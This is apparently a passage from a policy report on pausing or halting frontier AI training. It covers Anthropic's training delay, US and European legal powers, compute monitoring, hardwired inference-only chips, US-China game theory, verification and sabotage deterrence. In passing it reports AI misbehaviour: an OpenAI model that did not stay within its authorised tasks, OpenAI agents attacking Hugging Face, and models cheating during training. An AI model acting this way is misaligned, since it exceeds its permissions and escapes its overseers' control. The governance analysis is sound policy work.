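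The delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is better evidence that a company can slow down before anything goes wrong. Amodei says no incident caused it. Anthropic moved the start from November to January and says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not ready by then. Smaller research projects have continued. In recent months, the company has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work from teams that make its models more capable, and it is moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

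Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It also found that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" and warned investors that safety measures could cost the company revenue. Because a false statement there could bring legal penalties, the post accepts that there was some real delay. METR's team inside Anthropic could give a firmer answer if its terms let it confirm dates and check records of computing jobs.

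Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise. The company also released new models on 9 November, so the delay had not yet cost it any sales.

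Developers have postponed releases too. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. The company has now paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse more reliably. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks. These decisions protect customers and the public from misuse, but they do little to slow an intelligence explosion, because a developer can still use an unreleased model in its own research.

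The pauses show that developers can stop large parts of their research at short notice and stay in business, but not that anyone would do so for a year or while a rival was pulling ahead. The longest training pause with a stated length lasted weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

### Would rivals simply carry on?

Competition helped end Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause and has not eased. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which collects hostile reactions to Amodei's essay. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

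This is a good argument against relying on voluntary waits, but a much weaker one against a law that covers every American frontier developer, because all of them would lose the same number of days per generation and their order would change little. Even a company acting alone can manage Anthropic's 14-day wait, which set it back between two and nine days per model in the examples above. Eight voluntary waits of 90 days could set it back more than a year, and Amodei has not offered to go that far without his competitors. Häggström thinks it is morally wrong to make a delay depend on competitors, since a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that.

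Foreign developers are harder to include. Amodei puts the best Chinese models six to 12 months behind the American ones, and 90-day waits could use up all of that lead if Chinese companies kept working at full speed. A shorter wait would preserve most of it. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to slow Chinese companies down.

### Who would write the rules, and who would enforce them?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep newcomers out. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected to Amodei's September essay on similar grounds. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he did not want Anthropic's chief executive to decide how fast everyone should develop AI, because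 Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares.

The details of the proposal partly address this concern. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small firm could grow for years before the rules affected it. Waiting also hurts the leading company more than its competitors, which can catch up while the leader's best model goes unused. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Someone seeking protection from the law would be unlikely to request either. Anthropic would still benefit if Congress copied the company's definitions and thresholds. Legislators could reduce that advantage by taking evidence from smaller developers and from scientists with no stake in any AI company, and by publishing every change that a company requests.

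Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off. Chan and colleagues warn that an agency that can extend a wait "substantially" could abuse that power to favour one company. This danger grows with the discretion the law gives officials. A fixed 60-day wait for every frontier developer gives them almost none. They need more discretion to extend the wait, and much more to judge whether a model is safe enough to train.

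Congress could therefore make the fixed wait automatic and require independent findings and an expiry date for each extension, much as the Cato Institute proposes for emergency declarations. Each extension could also apply to every model of similar ability, and companies could challenge it in a court that would have to rule by a deadline.

### What counts as a frontier model, or as capability research?

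The terms that trigger the wait are vague, so a regulator would have to decide which models are at the frontier and how much better a new one must be before its capabilities are "significantly greater". A threshold based on computing power would miss gains from better algorithms, and companies can manipulate test scores, so the regulator could set a threshold for each and make a model wait if it passed either one. This would delay some harmless models, but only by a few weeks.

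"Capability research" is as hard to define as the safety work in a compute quota. If a team asks a new model to find out why an older one cheats during training, its answer may make the next model both more honest and more useful. A new model could also write thousands of practice problems for a safety project, and another team could later train a model on them. Under Anthropic's trial, the company decides which projects count as capability research.

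A law could make the line easier to enforce by banning all internal use of a new model during the wait except for projects on a short, published list. Developers would lose some harmless uses, such as help with payroll software, but auditors would no longer need to work out the purpose of every experiment. The computing logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record which model each job used, so an auditor could search them for the new model's name and check whether each project that used it was on the list.

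## Could a government halt frontier AI development?

A halt would stop the training of more capable models altogether, unlike a waiting period. The United States government could probably make its frontier developers stop within days, because they train their models in a few enormous data centres. But its legal grounds would be weak, because no American law clearly lets anyone order a halt. Whether a halt would do more good than harm depends mainly on how long it lasted and how it ended.

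### What American law allows

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Law & AI, looked for existing laws that the government could use to track and license frontier AI (*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, 2024). They concluded that a full licensing system would need new legislation. A halt is cruder than licensing, but without a new statute it would have to rely on the same laws.

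| Law | Condition for use | Power | Does it reach training inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president judges that an order would promote national defence | Put some contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities | Possibly, through chips and data centres |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A national emergency that comes largely from abroad | Regulate or prohibit dealings with foreign countries and nationals | Hardly, if the company and its chips are already in the country |
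| Communications Act, section 606(c) | War, a threat of war or another national emergency | Close radio stations and some electronic devices | Doubtful |
| Export Administration Regulations | An item, user or activity is on a controlled list | Require a licence to export goods, software or know-how | Only where foreign staff are involved |

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, comes closest to giving the US government this power. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to use this power against frontier training. The government could allocate chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or order companies that failed them to put other work first. Either would be unprecedented. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the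 Korean War, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials mostly used the Defense Production Act to increase production of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. When President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training, critics objected that the act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing, because safety testing is a normal part of making a product. The objection would be stronger against an order to halt AI development.

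The courts have also become less willing to find large powers in vague laws. In early 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the ruling used the "major questions" doctrine, under which judges doubt that Congress would hand over a vast power in ambiguous words. An order to stop a whole industry's research would raise the same doubt. Congress must also keep renewing the Defense Production Act. The extension that Rozenshtein describes ran only through September 2026, so any later order would require another extension.

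Officials may not need to win in court, however. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein writes that the threat only had to be credible enough to change the company's behaviour. A developer that received a formal order would probably obey it, since the act carries criminal penalties, and ask a judge to suspend it. A judge can do that within days, but it may also take longer. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills without relying on any statute, and the Supreme Court ended the seizure eight weeks later. Near the end of the 17-month path, the pace of progress more than doubles in about eight weeks, so even an order that later failed in court could be useful.

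The act also allows a less confrontational approach. Bullock and colleagues suggest that, with the president's approval, developers could use the act's protection from antitrust suits to agree on a pause, or on how fast to increase the size of their training runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for shared limits of some kind, so developers may be more willing to agree than they were in 2024. The agreement would not bind a developer that did not join.

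The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the usual basis for American sanctions. It applies to dealings involving a foreign country or national, so it does not cover an American company training a model in Texas on chips it already has. A president could try to use it to block imports of new chips, most of which come from Taiwan, but that would do little in the first months to stop a developer whose data centres were already full of chips.

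Bullock and colleagues note that Section 606(c) of the Communications Act, sometimes called an internet "kill switch", covers devices that might include computers and servers, but they think the government is unlikely to use it. Congress extended the law to devices in 1951 to keep enemy bombers from navigating by American signals, so a judge could well refuse to apply it to a data centre.

Export controls are the fastest of these tools. On 26 August 2022, the Commerce Department sent the chip designer Nvidia a letter that immediately required it to have a licence to sell certain chips to China and Russia. Under the rules, showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. If the department listed unpublished methods for training frontier models, developers might need licences for many of their researchers. This would disrupt training without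 banning it, and companies could challenge it as a limit on free speech. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software.

A new statute would remove most of these doubts, and Congress can pass one quickly in an obvious crisis. It approved the 2008 bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed. But in an intelligence explosion, legislators might have to act on measurements most voters have never heard of. They could instead pass the law in advance, with a trigger written into it.

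### Europe and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it.

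None of this is a direct power to stop training. The Commission could argue that reducing a systemic risk includes limiting how a company uses a model in its own research. But a developer that trained a new model in Texas and had not yet offered it in Europe would have a good argument that the rules did not cover that model. The threat of losing European customers might still influence a company that sells there.

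British ministers have broader powers, but over a smaller part of the industry. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act can requisition property and prohibit specified activities, which could in principle include research at Google DeepMind's London offices. Even if ministers could show there was an emergency, they could not switch off Google's data centres in other countries.

### Switching off a training run

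Frontier training is easy to find because it is so large. The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips at a data centre in Texas. Few organisations can afford anything similar. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4, which would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Regulating frontier training therefore means regulating a handful of very large companies.

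Chan and colleagues recommend that governments, developers and data-centre operators prepare ways to pause specific AI research workloads. They cite a 2024 paper on computing power in which Girish Sastry and others argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. Officials can find chips, count them and deny them to particular users, and only a few companies make them.

A data centre operator can see which customer is using which chips, how much power they draw and how much data they exchange, even if it cannot read the customer's code. Thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks are probably training a model. If the government ordered a halt to training, the operator could give the developer time to save the model's current state, then stop the job and block any other job of that size. Chips that answer customers' questions could keep running. Where a developer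 owns its data centres, as Google does, officials would have to give the order to the developer and send someone to check that it complied.

A halt of a few weeks would do little technical damage to a training run, because the developer could resume it from a saved copy. Developers already resume runs this way. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of faults.

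A long halt is harder to enforce because developers would have time to adapt, for example by spreading a training run across several sites. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* finds that the techniques for this have matured rapidly since 2023. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), stopping large runs for longer would require governments to move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, install hardware that can detect banned training, and track new chips from the factory. They would also need to restrict research that makes AI more capable or makes it easier to spread training across sites.

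*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes one design for such hardware. Each future AI chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would stop the chip's essential operations unless it received up-to-date permission. An attacker would therefore have to defeat a great many blocks. The design would not affect chips already in use.

### Research that needs few chips

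Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and trained their best model in three and a half days on eight chips. Monitoring electricity use would not reveal an experiment that small. Researchers can also work out ideas on paper during a halt and save them for later.

A government could respond by setting a very low limit on the computation used to train AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China do this. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, and require developers to declare and get approval for runs above 10²² (Ruiloba Portilla, *Inference Scaling and the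 Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, 2026). The coalition would also monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (MIRI, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026).

These numbers are reasonably consistent. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an unregistered cluster of 16 would need almost five years to reach the upper limit, so it could not do much. But it would reach the lower limit in 18 days, so it could still run many small experiments.

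Better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit on training runs. At the starting pace of the 17-month path, software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, so after three years a run at the upper limit would achieve what takes about 250 times as much computing power today. Research should slow down without large experiments, but nobody knows by how much. *Is a pause enforceable?* asks whether every such policy has a breakdown point, a size of training run below which no government can enforce the rules. If so, a halt can last only for a limited time, which depends on how well governments can restrain research that they can barely detect.

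An intelligence explosion would make a halt harder because AI systems would be doing the research. If a halt stopped training but allowed inference (the use of existing models), those models could still look for better algorithms. The software feedback loop would mostly stop because they could not train a successor, but they could prepare for one. *The Closing Window* therefore proposes monitoring inference on dangerous systems for forbidden work, including AI research. The tools for this are immature. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports no prototype that can verify inference reliably enough to be sure of slowing training substantially.

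### The "hardwired" pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed enforcing a ten-year halt through the design of AI chips. Two of them, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus how it would work. Factories would switch from chips that can train new models to "inference-only" chips, which lack some operations needed for training. Some of these chips could be made to run only models that had passed safety standards. Officials would register existing chips, check that nobody was training on them and phase them out as the new ones arrived.

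The plan relies on the fact that few companies can make advanced chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The machines that print them come only from the Dutch firm ASML, which gets its mirrors from a single German supplier. Fithian adds that expensive chips leave a long paper trail, because companies record both the purchase and the later tax deduction.

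Fithian and Holliday, writing with the economist Barry Eichengreen in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, argue that cheating would be hard to hide mainly because of its scale. Nobody could detect a small model training on a single computer, but they say that going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The cheater would have to convince the world all that time that the chips were being used for something else.

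This is convincing for the first few years but less so for ten. If algorithms became 100 times as efficient, a cheater could match Astra with little more than 1,000 chips. That gain would take about two and a half years at today's pace of improvement, or ten years if efficiency doubled only every 18 months, a quarter of today's pace. The authors accept that efficiency gains would affect how long the pause could last.

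Inference-only chips already exist, but only for small models. The Toronto startup Taalas sells a card with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), etched permanently into the silicon. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article, reports the company's claim that the card runs this model 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, although no independent test had confirmed it. If the silicon needed grows in proportion to the model, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 of these chips.

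The Taalas card also has space for an adapter, a small add-on that changes how a model behaves. Someone would have to train the adapter on another chip, but that takes far less computing power than training a whole model. The hardwired pause might therefore stop new frontier models while people continued to improve the old ones. Faster inference would also let people run more AI researchers on the same budget, and those researchers could prepare for the end of the pause.

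The plan would also be too slow if a warning gave a government only a few months. New chips take years to design and manufacture in large numbers, and until they are ready the pause would depend on monitoring existing chips with tools that Fithian admits are still in development. The plan might still follow a shorter halt imposed through orders to data centres.

### What a halt would cost

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned more than $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI, according to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*. Even if the whole sum bought chips that lasted five years, leaving them idle during a three-month halt would waste only about $35 billion, or 5%. Developers could reduce the loss by using the chips to serve more customers or do safety research.

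A halt of several years would weaken the reason for the spending, because investors are paying for future models and many contracts assume that those models will arrive. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, many of which run for years. If Anthropic could not train the models it expected to sell, it might be unable to pay, and the losses would spread to data-centre builders and their lenders. Fithian and Holliday argue that revenue from existing models would continue, so their pause would not crash the American economy. They may be right about revenue, but share prices would probably fall long before revenue did.

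The benefits lost to delay also grow with time. Even if AI would have prevented every death during a three-month halt, by the earlier arithmetic the halt would need to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than it lost. A ten-year halt would need to lower it by about 7.5 points. Both figures are too high, because existing models could still contribute to medicine during a halt.

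The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government could use a halt to favour some companies, as Chan and colleagues fear. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated. An administration with the power to halt training could stop the company that had resisted it and exempt the others as essential to national defence. It might also exempt its own military projects.

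Simple rules make favouritism harder. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a more flexible system in which officials assess how risky each company's work is. That system could reward safer methods, but the group concedes that it would hold up less well under a malicious or incompetent government because risk assessments are subjective. Limiting the size of everyone's training runs, including the government's, would leave officials much less discretion. Future chips could also require permission from several parties before they ran.

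Even a fair halt would help the companies already at the frontier. Nobody could overtake them by training a better model, so they could raise their prices. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge this danger and say regulation would have to stop developers from exploiting their position.

### Starting again

A halt can make later progress more abrupt. Suppose it lasts a year, during which the stock of chips doubles and researchers improve algorithms at half their former pace. The first model afterwards could use twice as many chips, each about 2.5 times as productive because of the better algorithms, so its effective computing power could jump fivefold. Without the halt, effective computing power would have grown about thirteenfold over the year, but in several steps that people could study as they happened.

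The longer a halt lasts, the more computing power accumulates. The plan in *AI 2040* includes a pause from 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, until 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power would keep growing even if everyone obeyed the pause, so a secret project begun late in the pause would need less time to reach the level where AI development had stopped than one begun early. If the stock of chips doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years.

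Ajeya Cotra prefers a slow climb in AI capabilities, which would avoid a sudden jump but requires measuring how far each model has advanced. That is much harder than checking whether anyone is running a large training job. In an emergency, a government might have to start with a halt because it is the only rule officials can check.

The government could then control the restart by limiting the size of training runs. If the number of chips had grown 32-fold over five years, officials could let the largest permitted run double every six months, which would spread the increase over two and a half years. Algorithms developed during the halt could still cause a jump in capabilities, so the first runs should be smaller than the last ones before the halt. The hardwired pause would prevent a stockpile of training chips by retiring the chips that can train models. But if the alarm turned out to be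 false, developers would have to wait for factories to start making training chips again.

### How strong the evidence would have to be

The earlier worked example can include a three-month halt. Suppose this halt costs 10 units, a tenth as much as the long halt, and averts 10% of the loss. Like the other figures in the example, these are illustrative. The last column allows for a 20% chance that a long halt backfires by driving the work to less careful developers.

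| Probability of an explosion | Short delay, benefit minus cost | Three-month halt | Long halt | Long halt that may backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (one signal) | 7.7 | 7.4 | −48 | −69 |
| 46% (two independent signals) | 22 | 36 | 37 | −18 |
| 80% | 39 | 70 | 140 | 44 |

The three-month halt is better than doing nothing once the probability passes 10%, but it is better than the short delay only above 18%. One weak signal is therefore not quite enough to justify the halt. METR's finding at Anthropic is stronger than one weak signal. Still, two outside assessments at different companies would be a much better basis for a short halt if both found a pace well above double and ruled out ordinary causes.

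A three-month halt is also unlikely to let a rival country catch up, though a long one might. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A government could use the three months to find out whether the explosion was real and whether other countries would stop too.

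The long halt becomes a better choice than the short one when the probability of an explosion reaches about 45%, but only if the long halt is certain to hold. If it has a 20% chance of backfiring, it is never the better choice, even if an explosion is certain. A long halt therefore needs strong evidence that AI is still increasing the pace of AI research and that no other developer or country could continue undetected.

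## Would rival countries respond to the same alarm?

If the United States halted its AI developers, an intelligence explosion could still begin in China, and vice versa. A government that fears this may let its companies continue even if it takes a warning seriously. Whether both countries would stop depends on what each expects to gain by racing and how confident each is that the other has stopped.

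### A race between two countries

Suppose two rival countries each choose between holding back their AI research and racing ahead. The table shows what one country gets, and the other faces the same choice.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If racing against a restrained rival is worth 4, because the winner would dominate the loser, then racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin sees the same problem among American AI companies, none of which wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage.

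The payoff for racing while the rival holds back might be only 2, because a country that races could also lose control of what it builds. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A country that shares this fear does best by holding back, provided its rival does too. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3q on average, while racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better only if q is above 50%. Two governments that understood the danger could still race because neither trusted the other.

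An alarm can help by convincing leaders that winning the race would be worth 2 instead of 4. But it has to convince both governments, because if only one believes it, the other will keep racing, and the first will expect this and race too.

An alarm could also make the race worse. If officials in Beijing learned that AI had doubled the pace of research in California, they might mainly conclude that AI will make its owner powerful. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals who expected this might threaten or take pre-emptive action. METR's measurements of research speed are mostly evidence of AI's power, so an alarm meant to encourage restraint abroad should also include evidence that the winner might lose control of its AI, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

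Recent diplomacy suggests that a shared scare can change governments' minds. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes how American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the conversation to American export controls. By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which could break into computer systems, had alarmed both governments enough that they were quietly discussing an emergency channel. This is only weak evidence that an alarm would produce restraint, because talking is much easier for a government than slowing down.

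Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, has said that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal for limits as a trap. They would have little reason to trust a warning based on evidence that an American company had redacted. Chinese scientists would need to examine the data themselves, or find the same speed-up in a Chinese laboratory.

### How large is the American lead?

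Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. This is close to the more recent estimates mentioned earlier. The true gap may be wider, because such comparisons rely on released models and American companies have not released some of their best ones.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by an average of about three months. This may be shorter than the Chinese lag partly because open models include American models such as Meta's. Open models make restraint harder because nobody can recall them. If the United States and China both stopped training, a third country or a secret project could start from a model only months behind the frontier.

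Chips give the United States a larger advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is probably "many years behind" in making its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China has made up part of the shortage by using chips abroad. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chip sales and overseas rentals.

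One country's lead in AI can make agreement easier or harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks President Trump is more willing to approve talks because he is confident America is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. A country with no hope of winning would have more reason to accept limits, as long as it believed the leading country would accept them too.

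As an intelligence explosion speeds up, the same lead in time gives a country, like a company, a bigger advantage. If two countries follow the 17-month path six months apart, the leader's software is about 2.5 times as good as its rival's when the leader fully automates its research, and about 50 times as good when the leader completes its ninth doubling. This widening gap would make the leader more tempted to continue and the follower more afraid. Theft could close the gap, as it often did in the war games. Even so, an agreement would be easier to reach before full automation, while the leader has less to give up.

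### Checking that a rival has stopped

Verification can make restraint possible even between countries that barely trust each other. In the example, let d be the probability that a country catches a cheating rival soon enough to resume its own research without falling behind. If that happens, both countries race, so the cheater gets 1 instead of 4 or 2, and the country that caught it gets 1 instead of 0. If successful cheating is worth 4, secretly racing against an honest rival yields 4 − 3d on average, which is less than the 3 from holding back when d is above one third.

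The next table shows how confident a country would have to be in its rival's restraint before holding back became the better choice.

| Chance of catching a cheater in time | Confidence needed if cheating pays 4 | Confidence needed if cheating pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No amount is enough | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 10% |

If verification has an 80% chance of catching cheaters, leaders' belief in the alarm has little effect on whether they keep an agreement. Good verification could therefore sustain an agreement between governments that still disagree about the danger.

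But inspectors would have to detect cheating quickly. If a country secretly began the 17-month path while its rival stood still, its software would be about 1.6 times as good after three months and 13 times as good after a year. The rival could probably recover if it discovered the cheating after three months, but it might not be able to after a year.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI work, including security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues found that countries could check many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology, even if relations stayed as hostile as they were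 then. They expect that countries could verify some agreements fairly soon but would need years to prepare for others.

Nobody has built a complete system, so the times in this table are rough estimates.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power records and spying | Large data centres | What the chips are doing | Already in use |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower protection | Secret projects that many people know about | Small, loyal teams | Months |
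| Inspectors at declared data centres | Missing chips and large training runs | Undeclared sites | Up to a year after an agreement |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | The size and type of each job | Banned work disguised as permitted work | One to three years |
| Security features inside new chips | Unauthorised use of those chips | Older chips | Three years or more, plus years to replace old chips |

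Inspectors can start work quickly once governments agree, but reaching agreement can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union took most of the 1980s to agree on a treaty to destroy their medium-range missiles. They signed it in December 1987, and inspectors began visiting bases the following July.

At a declared data centre, inspectors could count the chips and compare the total with sales records. They could also rerun short, randomly chosen parts of a training run to see whether the results matched the developer's saved copies. Even at an enormous site, if a developer used 1% of its chips for banned work, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the misused chips.

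Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. A frontier training run on 100,000 chips would draw roughly 150 megawatts or more, which is hard to hide from satellites, but a few thousand smuggled chips in an ordinary industrial building would be much harder to find. The new American rules might make verification harder. Foreign operators can see how much computing power a Chinese customer rents, but they would know much less about a data centre in China that replaced the rented capacity.

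Automated AI research would be the hardest thing to check. Automated researchers can run on the same chips that answer customers' questions, and a device that measured only power and network traffic might not distinguish the two uses. Inspectors could read the models' output, but each country would fear that the inspectors would steal its algorithms. A waiting period would be especially difficult to enforce abroad, because inspectors would need to know which model had done each piece of research. It would therefore be better for an early agreement to limit large training runs, because the loop could not progress far without them.

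Baker and colleagues caution that many of the necessary tools don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. If a strong signal arrived next month, the two governments would have to rely mostly on intelligence agencies, inspectors and informants. These might be enough to support a three-month halt, but probably not one lasting several years. Governments could start building the monitoring devices now without agreeing to any limits on AI.

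### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries could also threaten to sabotage a rival that refused to stop. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would disable the rival's project. Each side would expect this, so neither would make such a bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang particularly want to deter rivals from fully automating AI research.

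Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. A state might begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then secretly interfere with its training runs. If that failed, it could hack a data centre's power supply or cooling systems and, as a last resort, destroy the building. They argue that major powers are already in roughly this position, since AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of their work.

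Sabotage would not need the rival's consent, and it doesn't always lead to war. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2009. Iran did not go to war in response, but it replaced the machines and later installed many more. An attack on an AI project might also only delay it, because its staff would still know the methods and might have copies of the model elsewhere.

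Unclear red lines are a serious weakness of deterrence. Frontier developers already use AI throughout their research, so a rival would have to decide how much automation justified an attack. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could give only a wide range for how much AI had sped up the company's research, and foreign spies would usually know less. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't observe AI progress well enough for deterrence to be reliable, because they might miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project.

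The risk of war limits how believable a threat to attack is. In the two-country example, suppose one country has held back while the other races, and an attack on the racer would certainly work. The restrained country gets 0 if it does nothing. If it attacks, it gets 1 if there is no war and −20 if there is. Attacking makes sense only if the chance of war is below about 5%, which would be hard to guarantee against a nuclear power. If the country instead valued losing the race at −5, it would accept a chance of war of up to about 29%. An alarm about a rival's progress could therefore make both the threat more believable and war more likely.

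A threat of sabotage also encourages secrecy. A country that expected an attack would have reason to bury its data centres, spread them out or move its most important research onto a small number of hidden chips. Each of these steps would make an intelligence explosion harder to detect. Accidents would become more dangerous too, because a government might mistake another country's runaway AI agents for the start of an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a researcher, Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would reassure the other in such a case.

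### Plan A

Plan A, the long slowdown and pause that the AI Futures Project proposes in *AI 2040*, relies on agreement between countries rather than deterrence by sabotage. Both approaches require countries to know what their rivals are doing. A country that lets inspectors in under Plan A gets restraint from its rival in return, but if the rival were threatening sabotage, the same openness would show it what to attack.

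Plan A would also let countries continue to benefit from AI as they slowed down. Its main difficulty is that the agreement has to last so long. The United States will hold three presidential elections before 2040, and any new president might want to leave. Verification can also fail, even between countries with decades of practice. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

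The two approaches can overlap. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour more transparency between rivals. A country that joined Plan A would still need a way to respond if inspectors found a violation or had to leave. It could restart its own training or cut off the supply of chips before it considered sabotage. Verification is the better priority for governments now, because it would make a negotiated slowdown possible and reduce the risk of an attack based on a mistake.

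### What governments had agreed by December 2026

None of the agreements or proposals that governments had announced by early December 2026 would oblige anyone to slow AI research after an alarm.

| Agreement or proposal | Who supports it | What it commits them to do |
|---|---|---|
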